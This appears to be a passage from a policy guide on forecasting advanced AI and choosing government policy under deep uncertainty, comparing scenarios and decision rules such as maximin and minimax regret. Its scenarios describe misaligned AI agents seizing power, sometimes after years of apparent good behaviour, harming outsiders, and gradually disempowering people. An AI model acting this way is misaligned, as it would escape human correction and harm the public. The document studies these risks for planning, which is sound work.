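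The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published the first results from a panel of experts in November 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Answers varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

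A year later, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slowed down. That is about two decades earlier than the 2047 median in Grace's survey, although the survey's milestone covered every task, not just white-collar work. New evidence explains part of the difference. METR had since estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. But the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had expected far earlier dates than the survey's median even before this evidence appeared.

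Nobody can yet tell which forecasters of human-level AI deserve more trust. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance, and anyone can check this within a season or two. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters of human-level AI have no such record, because nobody can score a forecast of a one-off event until it happens. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions, may not do as well on this one, and no evidence shows whether their forecasting skill matters more here than AI researchers' knowledge of the technology. In a 2022 tournament that rewarded people for persuading one another, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and superforecasters at about 0.4%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

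When growth is fast, small disagreements about its rate lead to very different forecasts within a few years. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This is the computing power available to AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At that rate, it would grow 100,000-fold in five years. If the true rate were fivefold, the increase would be about 3,000-fold, or 32 times smaller. They conclude that a median forecast may be of very little use to decision-makers.

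Ministers need to know whether a particular policy would raise or lower the chance of an event. As Sarma and colleagues note, knowing that the chance is 20% does not tell them this, even if the forecast is accurate. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for advanced AI in the same way.

### How to build a set of futures

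A planner starts with drivers, the uncertain factors that could change what the government should do. The planner then gives each driver a few possible values, lists every combination, discards the impossible ones and groups the rest until a handful remain. Planners call this morphological analysis. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used it in *Advanced AI* to write five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

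They began with 25 drivers and cut them to nine. They dropped public backlash because its main effect is to make a treaty or a slowdown more likely, and they dropped job losses because those depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The nine include whether AI automates AI research, whether anyone finds a reliable way to align systems that people can no longer check, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding agreement to restrict development.

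Each driver has two values, with a threshold between them. AI research counts as automated, for example, if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast. Nine drivers give 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. The team then removed those that it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, which removed a quarter of the combinations. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. It decided not to give each scenario a probability.

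Discarding combinations is the riskiest step because it can remove a future that matters. For example, governments might start an arms race because they expect automated research, before anyone has achieved it. The team also discarded every combination with one developer at least a year ahead of all others, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. It reasoned that the first two could not both be true, but under its definitions they would be if the developer a year ahead were Chinese. Many governments would want to consider that future. A planner should write down the reason for every exclusion and ask someone with a different view of AI to check it.

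The finished scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether automated research drives rapid progress towards autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off. They also differ mainly in whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

| Scenario | Assumed yearly growth of the largest training run, at the start | Main events | The two endings |
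|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5-fold | Progress stalls and AI settles into useful but narrow jobs | Cheap AI spreads widely, or criminals use open models for waves of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | 3-fold | A few companies dominate with capable agents that still need oversight | AI workers drive growth, or the companies become too strong for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | 3.25-fold | A major AI incident slows development | Progress continues carefully under licence, or competition undermines the pause |
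| Arms Race | 3.25-fold | The United States and China back rival national projects | War follows an invasion of Taiwan, or the two sides settle into a long stand-off |
| Take-off | 3.5-fold | AI speeds up its own development | AI systems try to consolidate power, or the lead is spread across more developers and countries |

The Plateau scenario has proved the least accurate so far. In it, general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks and progress has levelled off by late 2026, but in reality METR's time horizon had reached about a week and was still growing fast. The scenario is still worth keeping, because Genewein and colleagues think the current approach to AI could reach its limits by the end of the decade. It needs updating, though, because a plateau at a much higher level would require a different government response from the plateau in the scenario.

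### Where the main positions fall

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known single scenario, is at the fast end of the range. It describes an American company that automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using misaligned systems, which eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, but a small group holds a great deal of power.

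The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its writers considered most likely, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. The writers' medians were later because they thought AI might also take much longer. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story.

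Then their dates moved closer again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the range that each author thought 80% likely to contain the date. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070, although they had built the same model and studied the same evidence. By November, the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

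The forecasters were right to revise their estimates when the evidence changed. But a government that based its plan on the latest median would have slowed its preparations in January and rushed them in November. The scenario remains useful as one possible future, whatever its date.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It belongs near Diplomacy, and shows that a detailed scenario can describe success as well as disaster.

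*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is mainly about how fast people and organisations put new abilities to use, whereas the Centre's first variable measures how fast AI's abilities grow. The paper therefore fits near Plateau less well than it first appears to. Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish between the growth of abilities and their adoption in their "missing quadrant" essay. None of the five scenarios obviously covers rapid progress in the laboratory with slow change outside it.

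Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes society. Productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

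*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an outcome that depends on neither of the Centre's variables. Businesses, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles, that need shrinks without anyone planning it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters. Each change also makes the next one easier, because wealth buys political influence, which can then shape the rules that govern wealth. People could end up unable to change course even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

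One objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people what was happening and help them stop it. That might work if people could act together. But an AI system that faithfully serves one company will help it compete, even when everyone would be better off if all companies held back. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can still coordinate once AI has made competition faster, and aligning each system with its user does not ensure that they can.

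The goal in RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the opposite outcome, in which humans and AI coexist while humans "retain meaningful agency", which roughly means that people can still direct their own future. According to the paper, this also requires a global security system that keeps rivalry between states stable enough for people to build such an arrangement. It is hard to tell whether people are losing this control, because no announcement marks when it ends. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, who modelled how AI could erode human agency over time.

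Coexistence and gradual disempowerment could look the same on the Centre's two variables, the speed and concentration of progress. They differ in whether people can still change course, so the government needs to treat that as a separate driver.

### What each comparison brings forward and hides

A planner who starts from one comparison usually thinks first of the outcomes it suggests. The table lists these outcomes next to those the comparison makes easy to miss.

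| Comparison | Outcomes it brings forward | Outcomes it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful agent | A system pursues a goal at people's expense, by accident or by seizing power | People come to depend on systems that have no goals of their own |
| Alien mind | A system that behaved well fails in a way nobody foresaw | Harm that is easy to foresee, such as misuse by criminals |
| New species | Conquest, or competition for land and energy | A slow handover that people choose, one convenient step at a time |
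| Tool | People use AI well or badly and remain in charge | Agents that break rules to finish a task, and gradual dependence |
| Normal technology | Slow adoption, uneven benefits and accidents that institutions can absorb | AI that speeds up its own development faster than institutions can respond |
| Cultural technology | Power for those who own the models, and ideas that grow more alike | An agent that acts on its own and harms outsiders |

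Gradual dependence or a slow handover appears in the hidden column more often than any other outcome. This may be because most comparisons are about what AI is like, while a slow handover depends on what people do with it. The species comparison can suggest this outcome, as when Butler imagined machines keeping people the way people keep horses, but most who use the comparison today have conquest in mind. Peaceful cooperation is also easy to miss because it appears in neither column. Even the species comparison allows for it, since honeyguides cooperate with the people who follow them to bees' nests.

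The outcome people expect can quickly shape the advice they give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after the invention of human-level AI. Those who thought it would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to cut short its usual procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left, and therefore on what they meant by human-level AI.

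### Common errors in a list of outcomes

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion was only one of the things that could have led to a break. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written. *AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures. Its detail helps planners find weak points in a plan, but planning for that story alone would be a mistake.

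Other planners consider only the two extremes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that debate still follows 1990s science fiction, in which machines either eliminate humanity or make humans "as gods". In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) sorts public narratives about AI more finely, into hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Even these four labels can leave out futures in which people live comfortably but have little say, because one observer might call such a life normal and another a disaster.

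A list can also lack good futures. If AI does only harm in every listed future, "halt" will look best under almost any rule, because the list includes no benefits that a halt would give up. Similarly, a list without bad futures would make "proceed" look best. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought those futures unlikely. That is reasonable in a warning, but a government that used the scenarios to decide whether to ban open models would see mainly the reasons for a ban.

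### The four futures of the running case

The government needs far fewer than 512 combinations. Three drivers, each with two values, cover most of what its advisers disagree about:

- whether AI systems remain tools that do limited jobs under people's direction, or become agents that work for long periods on their own;
- whether the systems' goals conflict with what people want;
- whether people keep enough influence to change course.

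These give eight combinations. Two drop out because a tool has no goals of its own that could conflict with anyone's.

| Type of system | Do its goals conflict with people's? | Do people keep their influence? | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | Yes | Controlled tool |
| Tool | No | No | Gradual fading |
| Agent | No | Yes | Cooperating agents |
| Agent | No | No | Gradual fading |
| Agent | Yes | No | Misaligned takeover |
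| Agent | Yes | Yes | None: a passing stage |

The last row resembles the summer of 2026, when agents harmed outsiders and people could still respond. That situation is unlikely to last as systems grow more capable. Either people correct the agents' goals, which leads to cooperating agents, or people lose control. Two rows share a future because a government would have to do much the same things whether people hand their decisions to tools or to agents.

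**Controlled tool.** AI does a great deal of intellectual work, but people set the tasks and can stop the systems. Life still changes considerably. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if AI never became more capable. The government's main tasks are to spread the benefits, prevent misuse and help people whose jobs disappear.

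**Cooperating agents.** AI agents run long projects, negotiate and make many decisions without asking people first. Their goals fit well enough with people's, and people can still overrule them. This outcome may bring the largest benefits, and the government would have to decide who is responsible for what an agent does and which decisions people must keep.

In a **gradual fading** of human influence, companies, officials and voters hand one decision after another to AI because it decides faster or better. No AI system rebels, and many people may become richer. Eventually people can no longer change how the economy or the state works, even if most of them want to. To prevent this, the government would have to protect human influence early, while the handover still looks like ordinary progress.

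**Misaligned takeover.** AI agents whose goals conflict with people's gain enough power that people cannot stop or correct them. This could happen quickly or after years of apparent good behaviour. The government must act beforehand because, by definition, it could not reverse the takeover afterwards.

Each of the four futures describes how AI and the rest of the world turn out, not what the government decides. A halt at home could make some futures less likely, but it would not rule any out, because developers abroad might carry on. The government can therefore assess how each of its three options would perform in all four.

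The list leaves out some of the Centre's endings, such as a war over Taiwan. A planner should add a fifth future only if the government would need to do something for it that the other four do not call for. A strong candidate is a future in which a few people use obedient AI to seize power, because better control over AI would make that worse. For now, the government can treat this as a version of the controlled tool and ask who would be giving the AI its orders under each safeguard it considers.

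## Choose a rule for deciding without agreed probabilities

Suppose the government's analysts score each of its three options in each of the four futures, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The twelve scores below are made up, but an adviser could defend the pattern.

| Option | Controlled tool | Cooperating agents | Gradual fading | Misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 90 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
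| Allow on conditions | 75 | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 50 | 45 |

Proceeding brings the largest benefits if AI turns out well. Setting conditions loses some of those benefits but helps people keep their influence and limits the damage if the systems are hostile. A halt loses most of them. Its score of 45 in the last column assumes that a halt at home would delay or soften a takeover. If developers abroad carried on, the score could be far lower.

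The scores also reflect a judgement about values. Compared with halting, proceeding gains 50 points in the controlled-tool future and loses 45 in a takeover, so the analysts treat the gain and the loss as about equal. In the first section's example, the loss was nineteen times the benefit. A minister who accepts that ratio would have to score proceeding at about −900 in a takeover. Ministers who disagree this much need separate tables, because no decision rule can reconcile their scores.

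### Four decision rules

Write *v*(*a*, *f*) for the score of option *a* in future *f*, and *p*(*f*) for the probability of that future. The **expected value** of an option is its average score, weighted by probability:

EV(*a*) = sum over all futures of *p*(*f*) × *v*(*a*, *f*)

One adviser gives the four futures probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of the table. Proceeding then scores

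0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 71,

against 69.5 for conditions and 42.5 for a halt. A second adviser thinks takeover twice as likely and uses 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Now conditions win with 65, against 62 for proceeding and 43 for a halt. The advisers agree about nine-tenths of the probability and still recommend different things. Proceeding beats conditions by 15 points in each of the two good futures and loses by 30 in each of the others, so it comes out ahead only if the good futures together have a probability above two-thirds. The first adviser puts them at 70% and the second at 60%.

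The other three rules need no probabilities. **Maximin**, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, looks at the worst score each option could get and picks the option whose worst score is highest:

choose the *a* with the largest value of min *v*(*a*, *f*)

The worst scores are 0 for proceeding, 30 for conditions and 40 for a halt, so a halt is the maximin choice. That would be true even if conditions scored 100 in every future except takeover. But if a halt scored below 30 in a takeover, the maximin choice would be conditions, so the argument about developers abroad could change the result. Maximin is reasonable only in rather special circumstances, which matter most when a government considers restricting AI before anyone has proved harm.

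**Minimax regret**, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one for the same future. Regret is the shortfall:

*r*(*a*, *f*) = (best score any option gets in *f*) − *v*(*a*, *f*)

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Controlled tool | Cooperating agents | Gradual fading | Misaligned takeover | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
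| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Allow on conditions | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Halt | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Conditions are the clear choice under this rule. They are the best option in only one future, but they are never much worse than the best option in the others. Halting, the best option under maximin, has the largest regret of all because this rule counts missed benefits as well as disasters.

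Climate economists use both rules. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) reviews their work and finds that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. In one study Cai describes, Iverson applied minimax regret to a standard model of the climate and the economy. The uncertain quantities included how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how much damage warming does, and how much weight to give the environment against growth. The last is a question of values, so minimax regret can also cover some disagreements about values, provided that people can express them in the scores.

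**Robust satisficing** means choosing the option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. ("Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good-enough option.) For a threshold *T*,

*N*(*a*) = the number of futures in which *v*(*a*, *f*) ≥ *T*,

and the rule picks the option with the largest *N*. At a threshold of 50, conditions pass in three futures, proceeding in two and a halt in one. At 35 a halt passes in all four and conditions still pass in only three, so halting wins.

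| Rule | Proceed | Allow on conditions | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, first adviser | 71 | 69.5 | 42.5 | Proceed |
| Expected value, second adviser | 62 | 65 | 43 | Allow on conditions |
| Maximin (worst score) | 0 | 30 | 40 | Halt |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 45 | 15 | 60 | Allow on conditions |
| Satisficing at 50 (futures passed) | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allow on conditions |
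| Satisficing at 35 (futures passed) | 2 | 3 | 4 | Halt |

At a threshold of 80, proceeding would win because it passes in two futures, while conditions pass in only one. A minister who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore get any of the three answers. The cabinet should agree beforehand what counts as good enough and describe it in words rather than points. For instance, it could require that elections, hospitals and the power supply still work and that people can still change how they are run.

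### How a comparison can settle the matter first

As the previous section noted, a list without bad futures favours "proceed" and a list without good ones favours "halt". This effect can be so strong that the choice of decision rule makes no difference. Suppose the cabinet hears only from an adviser who thinks of AI as a tool, or at most as a helpful partner, and so lists only the controlled tool and the cooperating agents. In the payoff table, proceeding scores 90 and 100 in these two futures, conditions 75 and 85, and a halt 40 and 40. Proceeding is best in both, so the cabinet would choose it whatever probabilities it assigned, and would also choose it under maximin or minimax regret.

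Now suppose it hears only from an adviser who thinks of AI as a rival species and lists only the last two futures. The worst scores are 0 for proceeding, 30 for conditions and 45 for a halt. The largest regrets, in the same order, are 45, 15 and 10. Halting is the best option under both maximin and minimax regret. With all four futures on the list, conditions were the best option under minimax regret, so the choice under that rule has changed without any new evidence about takeovers.

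With only these two futures, conditions still have a higher expected value than a halt if gradual fading has a probability above 60%. But an adviser who is thinking about conquest is unlikely to give it a probability that high.

A government that worries about bias in its advice should therefore check the columns of the table before it argues about the formula.

### Ellsberg's urn and the Bayesian reply

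Three of the four rules don't use probabilities, and many decision theorists think this is a mistake. The dispute goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes choices in which sensible people do not seem to use probabilities at all.

In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People first choose between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning $100 if a black one is. Many pick red. They then choose between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow", and many of those who picked red now pick "black or yellow".

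No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red in the first suggests that

*p*(red) > *p*(black),

while the second choice suggests that

*p*(black) + *p*(yellow) > *p*(red) + *p*(yellow).

Yellow cancels, which leaves *p*(black) > *p*(red). People who choose this way understand that 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow, but they prefer bets whose odds they know. Ellsberg regarded the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He thought such people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, though they do not exactly expect it.

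Bayesians hold that a rational person's beliefs always fit a single set of probabilities, which the person revises as evidence comes in. They regard the common choices in Ellsberg's urn example as an error, because a yellow ball pays the same under either bet in each pair and so should not affect the choice. The example shows that people dislike unknown odds, but not that a government should.

Their other reply is harder to brush off: whatever the government does, it will be acting as if it held some probabilities. Take a cabinet that halts because of maximin. A halt beats conditions only in a takeover, by 15 points, and loses by at least 10 points in every other future. For halting to have the higher expected value, the probability *p* of takeover must satisfy

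15 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 40%.

Even 40% is enough only if the cabinet gives the two good futures no chance. A Bayesian would ask the ministers to say whether they believe that and, if they don't, to explain why they are about to act as though they did.

The ministers could fairly answer that their choice can match a probability they don't believe, and that Ellsberg's pairs of choices match no probabilities at all. The Bayesian's question is still worth asking, because it turns "we must prepare for the worst" into a figure that people can challenge.

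The philosopher John Broome gives the Bayesian advice for climate policy, which is to "stick with expected value theory" and do your best with the probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) gives the usual objection that a policy that is best according to someone's best guess might be poor, or even catastrophic, according to other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. In the running case, the first adviser's best guess favours proceeding by a point and a half. It would be rash to rely heavily on so small a difference when the second adviser's figures are about as easy to defend.

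### Using a range of probabilities

Some philosophers and economists look for a middle course in imprecise probabilities, where a person's beliefs are a set of probability assignments instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each have exact views but disagree. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an online essay against precise probabilities, suggests that we should respond to some questions by suspending judgement and answering "none of the above".

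Suppose the government keeps cooperating agents and gradual fading at 20% each, allows anything from 10% to 20% for takeover, and assigns the rest to the controlled tool. As the probability of takeover rises across that range, the expected value falls from 71 to 62 for proceeding and from 69.5 to 65 for conditions, and rises from 42.5 to 43 for a halt. Every member of the committee ranks a halt below conditions, but they disagree about whether proceeding is better than conditions.

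*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) presents maximality as the leading candidate for a rule. Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability assignment in the set. Here, that rules out a halt and permits the other two options. A more pessimistic rule judges each option by its lowest expected value in the range. The lowest values are 62, 65 and 42.5, so this rule selects conditions, at 65. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit that much pessimism but surely does not require it.

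The advisers could not agree on a single probability, but they could agree on a range narrow enough to rule out one option. But if the government widens the range to include every possible assignment of probabilities, the pessimistic rule becomes ordinary maximin, and a halt ranks first again.

A small change to the limits of a probability range can also change which options maximality permits. Proceeding ranks above conditions until the probability of takeover reaches about 13.3%, when the order reverses. With a range of 10% to 13%, maximality therefore permits only proceeding, but with a range of 10% to 14% it also permits conditions. The essay *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects to maximality because plausible probabilities shade gradually into implausible ones, so a verdict can depend on where someone happened to set the limit.

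A puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga raises another difficulty. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if a certain statement is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the statement is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5. But the first bet has an expected loss if the statement's probability is above 60%, and the second has one if it is below 40%. A person whose range of probabilities extends from below 40% to above 60% may therefore refuse both bets, and maximality permits both refusals. Defenders of maximality can say that a rational person should judge the two bets as a package. A government has the same reason to judge its AI policies together, since two measures that each look doubtful alone may protect the country when combined.

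### Cluelessness about the long run

Looking further ahead makes the ranges wider. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts by distinguishing ignorance that is a problem from ignorance that isn't. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might be a dictator, but so might a descendant of the children who would have been born otherwise. Since nobody has any reason to think either outcome is more likely, the two cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

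In complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are real reasons to think that one action would have much better long-run effects, real reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments for and against a larger population, and they do not cancel out because they are not symmetrical.

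She says that large government decisions, such as going to war or raising taxes to pay for schools, have this structure. The choice about AI has it too, since a halt could either give people time to make AI safe or let less careful developers abroad take the lead. It would be arbitrary to call these two outcomes equally likely just because both are hard to assess.

Mogensen applies this to a choice most people would think easy, between the bednet charity and one that grants wishes to sick children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the bednet charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. But almost all the difference in expected value comes from effects over centuries, including tiny changes in the risk of human extinction, and there is very little evidence about those effects. If a sensible range of probabilities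 includes some that favour the wish charity, maximality does not require anyone to prefer the bednets. Mogensen admits that his argument for such a wide range relies largely on intuition.

A government that scored its twelve combinations by their effects over the next thousand years could end up in the same position, with all three options permissible and no advice on which to choose. Greaves leaves open whether the Bayesian reply is right that we should settle on some probabilities and act on them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, contrasts her caution with Mogensen's view that this reply is naive. Greaves also points out that everyday choices, such as which job to take, have the same structure, and that most people make them without being paralysed.

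A cabinet should write the time horizon next to the scores. A table that covers the next twenty years can guide a decision, though the ministers should know what it leaves out. Extending it to a thousand years would fill it with guesses, and the ministers would still have to choose.

### Two challenges to robust satisficing

Planners who work under deep uncertainty tend to favour robust satisficing, the rule closest to the methods that Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND. A track record cannot justify the rule, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way. The rule therefore has to be convincing in itself, and Mogensen and Thorstad see two obstacles to that.

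One problem is that counting the futures in which an option passes may implicitly bring in probabilities. It treats each future as equally important, much as if each had a probability of one in four. In the running case, with a threshold of 45, conditions pass in three futures and a halt passes in two. If an analyst splits the takeover future into three versions (sudden, gradual, and after years of good behaviour), all with the old scores, a halt passes in four of the six futures and conditions still pass in three. The halt now wins, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

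Instead of counting futures, a more careful version of the rule measures the share of probability assignments under which an option's expected value is good enough. If every way of dividing probability among the four futures counts equally, conditions reach an expected value of 50 under about 89% of assignments, proceeding under about 60%, and a halt under practically none. At a threshold of 35, a halt passes under all of them and conditions under 99.8%. Halting's clear lead in the simple count almost disappears here, because conditions fall below 35 only when takeover is close to certain.

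But equal weights on assignments look like probabilities about probabilities, and Savage argued long ago that these reduce to ordinary probabilities. Averaging over all the assignments gives each future 25%, so the government is back to expected value, with 55 for proceeding, 62.5 for conditions and 43.75 for a halt. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one assignment were correct. If the evidence is too thin to support any single assignment, there is no correct one to be uncertain about, and the share measures only how widely an option is supported. They are not sure how many people this will persuade. Their reply also doesn't help the simple version, because exactly one of the four futures will happen.

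The other obstacle is the word "satisficing", which suggests settling for good enough when one could choose the option that is best under the largest share of probability assignments. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed that alternative rule in the 1960s. In the running case it leads to the same choice, conditions, which are best under about 70% of assignments, compared with 26% for proceeding and 4% or 5% for a halt.

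Mogensen and Thorstad find an answer in voting theory by treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's rule gives each voter one vote, so similar options can split their support. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If voters are instead offered two versions of the combined policy, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, each may get 30%, and the tax wins. Satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so supporters of one version can vote for the other as well. Vote splitting matters for "allow on conditions" because officials could divide that option into any number of versions.

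The defence works only if the threshold is fixed. Planners in the RAND tradition usually define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding an option can still make a previously losing option win. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold, especially where catastrophe is possible. If every option scored 0 in a takeover, all of them would have zero regret there, but calling that result satisfactory would be odd.

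They tentatively conclude that robust satisficing can probably withstand both challenges if its users revise the standard version, though a different voting method, one that needs no threshold, might be better. A government can reasonably use the rule with a fixed threshold, but should not describe it as free of assumptions about probability.

### The frame around the rule

All these rules start from a completed table that lists the options, the possible futures and the consequences of each option in each future. Helgeson (2018) argues in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that philosophers have concentrated on choosing from this table and neglected the work of constructing it. He thinks that work accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

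One way to divide up the possible futures better is to start from the plan instead of the forecast. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The analysts first set a goal, that the reservoirs should have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year, and then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing system miss it. That left two futures, "too dry" and "wet enough", and a much simpler question for the climate scientists. Analysts in the running case could likewise ask what would have to be true for an outside audit to fail. But a division built around one plan may be a poor way to judge the others.

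A table can also go wrong if the choice changes how likely each future is. Decision theorists usually want the futures to be independent of the choice, and here they may not be. Suppose that the conditions cut the probability of takeover from 10% to 5% and raise the probability of the controlled tool from 50% to 55%. On the first adviser's figures, conditions would then overtake proceeding, by 71.75 to 71. Analysts have to decide whether to include such an effect in the probabilities or in the scores, and count it only once.

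Designing a new option can help more than choosing any particular rule. Suppose officials design a stricter version of "allow on conditions", in which developers train a system in steps and stop for an outside check after each one. Suppose it scores 70, 80, 60 and 42, which is five points lower than the original version in each of the good futures and twelve points higher in a takeover. Its worst score is now better than a halt's, so it is the maximin choice. It passes a threshold of 35 in all four futures and a threshold of 50 in three, and its largest regret is 20, close to the original version's 15. This removes much of the conflict between the rules. But officials may not be able to achieve the score of 42 in practice, because the whole improvement depends on the checks catching what they are meant to catch.

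### What to tell ministers when the rules disagree

Counting the rules that favor conditions is a poor argument for choosing them, even though they came out best in three of the six rows. Maximin and satisficing at a low threshold both guard against bad outcomes, so their agreement is not independent support, and an official could change the tally by adding another satisficing threshold.

The briefing should instead set out what a minister must accept to choose each option. With the scores above, a minister who chooses "proceed" must be confident that the two good futures together have a probability above two-thirds, and willing to accept a score of 0 if that confidence is misplaced. "Halt" makes sense for a minister who either wants the best worst case or insists on at least 35 points in every future, and who also believes that a halt at home would still do some good if developers abroad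 carried on. "Allow on conditions" suits a minister who doubts that the good futures are that likely and can accept a score of 30 in a takeover.

Evidence could help reduce the disagreement about whether developers abroad would follow a halt and whether audits work well enough to justify the 30. No experiment can settle whether 30 is tolerable, so ministers have to decide that, preferably before they see which option their decision favours. The briefing should record who supplied each score and probability so that others can try their own.

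If a different rule would change the choice, officials should say so on the first page of the briefing. In this case they could write: "We recommend allowing the systems on conditions. This option never scores more than 15 points below the best one. Ministers who cannot accept a score below 35 in any future should prefer a halt, or ask us for stricter conditions."

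## Test a plan against many futures and set the signals for changing it

That recommendation depends on twelve scores, each a single guess. "Allow on conditions" scores 30 in a misaligned takeover only if the outside audits work, and "halt" scores 45 only if developers abroad slow down too. Before it commits, the government can replace these guesses with ranges and look for combinations of values in which its preferred option would do badly.

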